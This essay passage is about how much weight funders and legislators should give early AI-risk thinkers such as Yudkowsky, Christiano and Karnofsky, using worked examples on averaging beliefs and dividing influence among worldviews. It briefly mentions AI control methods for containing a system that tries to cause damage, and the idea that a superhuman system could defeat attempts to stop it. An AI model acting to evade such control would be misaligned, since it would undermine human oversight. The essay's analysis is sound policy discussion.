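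Redwood Research also has a good claim to have helped address AI risk. Buck Shlegeris and his colleagues there developed AI control, a set of methods meant to keep a system from doing serious damage even if it is trying to. Control is now one of the three research areas from which Baig and colleagues took the human-written proposals for their study, so other researchers have clearly taken it up. Shlegeris and Olah both show that someone can see a problem early and also do useful technical work on it. But Matthews doesn't remember everyone he talked to at the 2015 conference, and the people he does remember include several who became well known, so we can't tell from them how common this is.

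Defenders also credited effective altruists with better-staffed government AI institutes, independent evaluators such as METR, and training programmes that bring new people into the field. Many of those people took lower salaries to do this work. A critic answered that these are only steps towards safety, and nobody has shown that they reduce the risk. One defender replied that AI hasn't yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. That is a good excuse, but it also means that effective altruists' ability to prevent a disaster, the most important achievement anyone could claim, is still untested.

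Both sides in these disputes need to apply the same standard to harm and to good. Anyone who says that another company would soon have scaled up language models should also allow that another researcher would eventually have looked inside them. In both cases, the early movers are responsible for the difference in timing. If interpretability would otherwise have begun five years later and the chatbot race one year later, they deserve credit for the five-year head start and blame for the lost year.

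More capable AI earns money at once and safety research often doesn't, so rivals were more likely to replace the early movers' work on capability than their work on safety. That counts in the early movers' favour, but it would count for more if their head start had produced a method that researchers could trust on systems more capable than today's. Christiano wrote in 2016 that developers might build human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and that nobody would know how to align it. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, revisited that post on its tenth anniversary. Christiano's prediction about how AI would develop looks excellent, and the problem he described is still open.

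## How much weight should the early movers get, and on which questions?

Nobody has a reliable way to align systems far more capable than today's, but funders and governments have to make decisions about AI anyway. Few of them have time to work through every argument, so they will defer to somebody. Effective altruists have argued for years about how to defer well. Some would average what informed people believe, while others would give each outlook a share of influence over decisions, an approach that rewards a different kind of track record.

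### Averaging beliefs

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) makes a thorough case for averaging estimates. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally able and have told each other all their reasons, but Adam still puts the probability that a tree is an oak at 80% and Beatrice at 40%. An outsider who knows nothing about trees should say 60%, and Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should too. If Adam moved the average toward his own figure because he felt Beatrice hadn't grasped how strongly the leaves suggest an oak, he would count the leaves twice, since they are what got him to 80%.

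Lewis gives more weight to people who are better placed to judge, and on most subjects he would give nearly all of it to the experts, though a good contrarian can still move the consensus. He compares people known for correctly disagreeing with experts to venture capitalists, because their bold guesses beat chance but still usually fail. Suppose 2% of long shots about technology come true, but 20% of one person's do. When that person backs a new one, a reader should raise its probability from 2% to 20% and still expect it to fail.

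On AI risk, it is hard to decide whom to include in the average. Lewis gives the example of asking in the early 1940s whether anyone would build an explosive many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones. Experts on explosives would generally have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', so the average depends heavily on which group is included.

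Counting only the views of people who have studied AI risk creates a bias of its own. Lewis notes that most philosophers of religion believe in God, although most philosophers don't, and suspects that this is partly because believers are keener to study the subject. People who find AI risk plausible are also keener to study it. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel suggests giving a lot of weight to the average view of smart people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on the question, but warns that this group may overestimate the danger for the same reason.

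### Dividing influence over decisions

Ngo once held much the same view as Lewis, and his blog post *Epistemic modesty* (2017) made very similar points a few days after Lewis did. By 2022 he had turned against averaging. In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022), he proposes working out what each worldview, which can be an ideology, a scientific theory or one person's outlook, implies a person should do. He then divides influence among the worldviews according to how useful their past recommendations were. Each worldview uses its share on the decisions that are most important by its standards, rather like a party bargaining in a parliament.

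His example is a student deciding whether to apply to MIT. One adviser thinks the student would very probably get in and then regret going. The other thinks the student has almost no chance of getting in but would love it there. Neither would advise putting much effort into the application.

Averaging can reverse this advice, as an invented example shows. Ana puts the chance of admission at 90% and the value of attending at −20, while Ben puts them at 2% and +100. Applying takes effort equivalent to 5 units of value. The application is worth −18 by Ana's estimates and +2 by Ben's, so neither thinks it is worth the effort. But the average chance is 46% and the average value is +40, which makes the application worth about +18. A student who averages the chances and the values separately will therefore apply, even though both Ana and Ben advise against it.

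Someone averaging advice can avoid this by keeping each adviser's answers together, since −18 and +2 average to −8. Ngo anticipates this reply, but thinks that people who defer usually average one question at a time. A reader does this when they take a probability of catastrophe from one group and an opinion about treaties from another.

His better reason for dividing influence is that it limits the effect of extreme views. Suppose one adviser claims that 10^52 future lives are at stake, as people told Matthews in 2015. Even with a tiny weight, that claim will dominate an average of expected values. If a funder instead gives the adviser control of 5% of the budget, the adviser can misdirect at most that 5%.

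Ngo also wants to judge records more by whether the predictions were novel and in the right direction than by whether the stated probabilities were exactly right. Someone who never believes extreme claims will nearly always be right, but may miss the one that mattered. Someone who gives nanotechnology a 90% chance of arriving within a decade will probably recommend the same work as someone who gives it 50%.

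But good predictions don't guarantee good advice. In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, Ngo imagined a version of Ray Kurzweil who correctly foresees that computing power will drive AI progress, but only because he thinks everything is determined and individuals can't change anything. This Kurzweil would have a good forecasting record and no idea which policies make a difference. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the parliament could handle this case, because a member with no preferences would never vote. Ngo answered that if this Kurzweil came to prefer one policy even very slightly, he would cast all his votes for it.

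Shah's stronger objection was that, in practice, most people make many predictions but give little advice whose results anyone can measure. Ngo accepts this and suggests using predictions as a proxy for the quality of advice. In 2022 he thought Yudkowsky's main effect had been to get people working on alignment much earlier, which he called robustly good. That judgment looks too generous in light of his 2026 essay on how the early movers helped DeepMind and OpenAI get started. If people should earn influence through good advice, the early movers should get less of it than their predictions alone would suggest.

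### Does a little more deference matter?

Ngo and Shah agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident. Ngo wanted readers to correct for this and then give Yudkowsky's worldview a lot of weight, and argued that the size of the correction would rarely matter. Shah replied that specific credences matter a great deal to people who have to make decisions now. His examples included whether funders should move nearly all their biosecurity money to AI, and whether to set up an organisation to solve Yudkowsky's health problems and how much to spend on it.

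Ngo did a sum for the health organisation. He assumed that its value depends mainly on whether a few claims behind Yudkowsky's research are right. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks this 90% likely and Ngo thinks it 10% likely. Halve Yudkowsky's figure for overconfidence, give the result 30% of the weight, and let everyone else agree with Ngo:

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

A funder who gave Yudkowsky no special weight would use 0.1. The extra deference therefore roughly doubles the grant's estimated value, and Ngo thinks a factor of two should rarely change a decision when so much else is uncertain.

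Shah began his reply by arguing that preventing a pandemic from ending humanity does lasting good only if AI doesn't end humanity anyway. He had heard that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99%, which would make such work worth a ten-thousandth of what it would be worth without AI risk. A participant guessed that the real figure was nearer 95%, which would still reduce the work's value to a twentieth.

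He also called Ngo's calculation a crazy way to assess a grant. By the same method, if one person is 70% sure that the advocates of deworming children are right and another is 50% sure, they can disagree about the value of deworming only by a factor of 1.4. The method leaves out how much good each of them thinks deworming would do.

Ngo's calculation works for a funder who already gives Yudkowsky's claims a 10% chance. For someone who starts at 0.1%, the same deference raises the probability to about 13.6%, which is 136 times higher. A small amount of deference can therefore greatly change a sceptic's view of a grant while hardly affecting a sympathiser's.

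Shah's twentyfold cut, however, requires almost complete deference. The table shows the effect of giving different weights to an estimate of 95% for a reader who would otherwise put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%.

| Weight on the 95% estimate | Reader's chance of catastrophe | Value of preventing other extinctions, compared with no deference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 100% |
| 30% | 35.5% | 72% |
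| 90% | 86.5% | 15% |
| 100% | 95% | 6% |

At a weight of 30%, replacing 95% with 99.99% lowers the last figure only from 72% to 70%. So Ngo is right that a reader who defers partially needn't worry much about exactly how overconfident Yudkowsky is. Shah's point holds for readers who adopt Yudkowsky's number outright, the group Garfinkel was worried about.

Ngo then explained that he would divide resources among worldviews, which made the calculation less relevant. Shah pointed out that the weights still matter, because cutting a worldview's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the funder's resources.

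How much a probability matters also depends on the downsides of the action being considered. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes a blogger who rejects Yudkowsky's near-certainty and puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%, but agrees that the situation is "very dire" and that the world should do a lot more to prevent a catastrophe. For measures with small downsides, such as more safety research, 2.6% and 95% lead to the same decision. They may lead to different decisions about measures that require large sacrifices or could backfire.

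### Why the early movers' advantage shrinks

In 2010, hardly anyone besides the early movers had studied AI risk. Now a reader can judge their arguments directly, and it would be a mistake to give a convincing argument extra weight because its author was early.

Readers who have read the argument and find it unconvincing can still move toward its conclusion, which EA Forum's *Epistemic deference* counts as deference. This can be sensible, because they may have missed something. Lewis suggests that people who think they have a powerful argument the experts don't know about should publish it and see how far the experts change their views. If the experts move only a little, the argument was probably weaker than its owner thought.

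The early movers have in effect taken this test. Many able people read their arguments and began to take AI risk seriously, but far fewer came to share Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Garfinkel, who had studied the arguments closely, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percentage terms, but stressed that his views were volatile.

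The early movers' lead in experience has also shrunk in relative terms. Someone who began thinking about AI risk in 2005 had 11 years of experience in 2016, compared with one year for someone who began in 2015. By 2026, they have 21 and 11 years. Much of the knowledge about today's systems is only a few years old, so both people have had equally long to learn it.

An early mover's share of the total weight should also depend on how many other informed people there are. If an early mover deserves three times the weight of any other informed person, that is three shares out of seven, or 43%, among five informed people in 2010, and three out of 502, or 0.6%, among 500 in 2026. The share falls less if the newcomers tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have an average correlation of 0.2, the other 499 people count as only about five independent ones, and the early mover has three shares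 out of eight. But many of the newcomers learned the subject from the early movers, so the average already includes the early movers' opinions.

The advantage hasn't shrunk equally everywhere. These weights are rough judgments, but they fit the evidence on how far good judgment carries over.

| Question | Weight for an early mover |
|---|---|
| Which neglected ideas deserve a closer look | Several times that of another informed person |
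| What AI will do in the next year or two | The same, unless the person's recent forecasts have been better |
| Whether a safety method will work | The same, or more for someone who has done good technical work |
| How likely a catastrophe is | The same or slightly more, with extreme figures pulled toward the middle |
| Which law or treaty would help | The same, and less than a specialist in that area of policy |

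### People who changed their minds late

A change of mind like Karnofsky's is evidence of open-mindedness, and rough numbers illustrate how strong that evidence can be. Suppose half of all thoughtful people are open-minded, and that good arguments change the minds of 60% of open-minded people and 20% of the rest. A person who has changed their mind then has a 75% chance of being open-minded. Someone who agreed from the start had no occasion to change their mind, so the estimate for them stays at 50%.

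Karnofsky's change of mind deserves more weight than most because he made it before 2016, when it could still embarrass him, and published an account of where he had gone wrong. Changing sides has since become much easier. In Shapira's interview *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, the economist Noah Smith explains that his estimate of the risk has risen tenfold, partly because of AI agents. This shows that he responds to evidence, but everybody can now see that evidence. Knowing that an estimate rose tenfold also leaves its current level unclear, since it could have gone from 0.1% to 1% or from 5% to 50%.

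*Ingroup Deference*, by the economist Philip Trammell (2023), uses a model to explain why a person's starting point matters so much. In the model, half of a population are sceptics, who begin with a credence of 1/3 in some claim, and half are enthusiasts, who begin at 1/2. Everyone knows this, but not who is in which group. One woman researches the claim. There is a 10% chance that her research justifies raising her credence by 1/6, a 10% chance that it justifies lowering it by 1/6, and an 80% chance that she learns nothing useful. Afterwards she announces a credence of 1/2.

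She may be a sceptic who found something or an enthusiast who found nothing. An outsider can't tell, but the enthusiast is eight times as likely, because useless research is eight times as common as research that favours the claim. The outsider sees a 1/9 chance that the claim's probability should rise by 1/6, and so raises it by only 1/54, or about two percentage points. A friend who knows that she began as a sceptic can add the full 1/6. A sceptical friend goes from 1/3 to 1/2, and an enthusiastic one from 1/2 to 2/3. A friend who knows that she was always an enthusiast adds nothing.

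Members of a community often know how its beliefs arose, which outsiders would find hard to learn. Trammell therefore recommends that effective altruists defer to one another more where the community's unusual beliefs came from research, and less where they came from the sort of people who join. On catastrophic AI risk, he would give their probability estimates only slightly more weight than other people's. Many of them were worried before anyone had done much research, and newcomers who found the idea crazy tended to leave. He would give them significantly more weight on whether AI will cause explosive economic growth, because he thinks many started with ordinary expectations and changed them after much study, as he did. On polyamory he would give them less weight than other people, because he thinks the community simply attracts people who are open to it.

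By this reasoning, Karnofsky resembles the sceptic who found something. Many of the pioneers resemble the enthusiast, so their continued worry adds little evidence. Yudkowsky is a mixed case. He did change his mind about the danger, since he was eager to build superintelligence before he came to fear it, and he later disavowed everything he had written before 2003. Garfinkel complains that Yudkowsky's accounts of this period explain why he was slow to see the danger of AI but don't address his failed forecasts.

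Ngo objected to Trammell that an unusual starting point can also earn trust. If effective altruists are open to science-fiction possibilities by temperament, and those possibilities keep coming true, then their temperament suits the world they live in. Trammell answered that outsiders can see the same record, and asked why insiders should think they know better how much it proves. Ngo has a point about AI, but the same openness led the Extropians to expect uploaded minds and revived cryonics patients, and a reader who trusts it has to count those expectations too.

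### Saying when a belief is borrowed

Deference does the most harm when it is hidden. Lewis continues his example with Charlie, who thinks the tree has a 40% chance of being an oak. The three people's own impressions, 80%, 40% and 40%, average 53%. But if Beatrice has already moved to 60% out of respect for Adam and doesn't mention it, Charlie will average 80%, 60% and 40% and get 60%, counting Adam's impression one and a half times. Lewis recommends keeping one estimate based on one's own impression and another that takes account of other people's views, and usually telling others the first.

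Benson-Tilsen makes similar recommendations in *Tools for deferring gracefully*. He considers it most respectable to investigate a question oneself and show the results, respectable enough to defer openly, and least respectable to defer while pretending not to. A person who defers can say whose view it is, which part they have checked, and what probability they would have given on their own. For example, someone might say that all the experts whose writing makes sense to them think alignment is hard, but that they haven't tried it themselves. A listener then knows that the speaker's only independent contribution is a judgment about which experts make sense.

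Being open about deference would help most with AI timelines. In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen wrote that most of the resources for reducing existential risk depended on a presumption that human-level AI was less than a decade away. He thought the consensus was overconfident and less of a consensus than it seemed. If people admitted that they believed in short timelines mainly because two well-known forecasters did, critics could argue with those forecasters directly.

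He would also like people to say what would make them stop deferring. For instance, a reader who trusts Yudkowsky's picture of runaway self-improvement could promise to trust it much less if AI improves itself without human help for several years and no runaway follows. The promise would be easy to check, even for someone who can't judge the theory.

Borrowed beliefs also make poor guides to action. They come without the detail that produced them, so the borrower can't tell how new evidence should change them, as Benson-Tilsen points out in *Dangers of deference*. Cotton-Barratt (2022) adds in *Deferring* that the right action usually depends on circumstances the adviser hasn't heard about. His extreme case is someone who reads an article and then imagines what its writer would advise. A legislator who works out an AI policy from an early mover's old essays is in that position. It would be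 better to ask the early mover directly, or to ask someone who has worked on arms control.

### A worked case: halting frontier AI

In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. Suppose a legislator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that attempting such a halt would do more good than harm, and wonders how much Yudkowsky's support should change her estimate. Garfinkel notes that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him, so the legislator is applying a test he didn't ask for.

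If an early mover's general warnings about AI have held up well, that makes the danger more credible. But those warnings don't bear on whether governments could enforce a halt, or whether secret projects would carry on regardless.

His full record is harder to establish because nobody has compiled it. Besides the failed forecasts about nanotechnology and his own team's AI, Garfinkel's admittedly one-sided list includes Flare, a programming language that Yudkowsky's institute was developing in 2001. According to its documentation, the developers expected to use Flare to solve problems that nobody could realistically solve in any other language. In most of these mistakes, he predicted something too dramatic, expected it too soon, or had too much faith in his own group's ideas. She should move his probabilities toward the middle and be wary of any deadline he sets.

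Next she looks for similar questions, where he recommended a course of action for the whole world, and finds at least two. He planned to build superintelligence before nanotechnology arrived, but dropped the plan after concluding that it neglected the difficulty of making such a machine safe. He then hoped that a small team could build a safe AI before anyone else, a plan Wei Dai criticised at the time. A halt is at least his third strategy. He deserves credit for abandoning the earlier ones, but this record gives her little reason to trust the new one on his word.

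His reasons deserve more of her time than his record does. He argues that nobody knows how to align a superhuman system and that humanity may not survive a failed first attempt. AI companies admit the first claim. The second is plausible for a system that could defeat every attempt to stop it. His near-certainty of disaster goes well beyond what these claims support, and the case for a halt also depends on whether one would work.

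The case for trying to halt AI development depends as much on the chance of success as on the chance of catastrophe, and being early about AI risk didn't teach anyone how to estimate the chance of success. Suppose a catastrophe would be a loss of 100 units, and an attempted halt a loss of 5 in forgone benefits and political effort. Suppose also that a successful attempt would remove half the risk. With a 30% chance of success, the attempt is worth making if the risk of catastrophe is above 33%. With a 60% chance, a risk of 17% is enough, but with a 10% chance, the attempt only breaks even when catastrophe is certain. These figures are invented, but any similar ones would give the same pattern.

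Finally, she asks what equally early people think. Soares agrees with Yudkowsky, but he worked at the same institute, so his view isn't independent. Hassabis and Amodei also made good early calls, and they are still building frontier AI. They have a commercial interest in continuing, so she might discount their example. Hanson has no such stake, and he doubts that one AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. If he is right, the risk is much less urgent.

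Suppose she gives Yudkowsky a tenth of the weight and reads him as 95% sure that a halt is worth attempting. That alone would raise her estimate from 30% to 36.5%. If she gives another tenth to an equally early person who is only 5% sure, her estimate would be 34%. She still wouldn't vote for a halt, but she would have good reason to pay for research into whether anyone could enforce one, since a convincing answer would change her estimate much more than either man's reputation.
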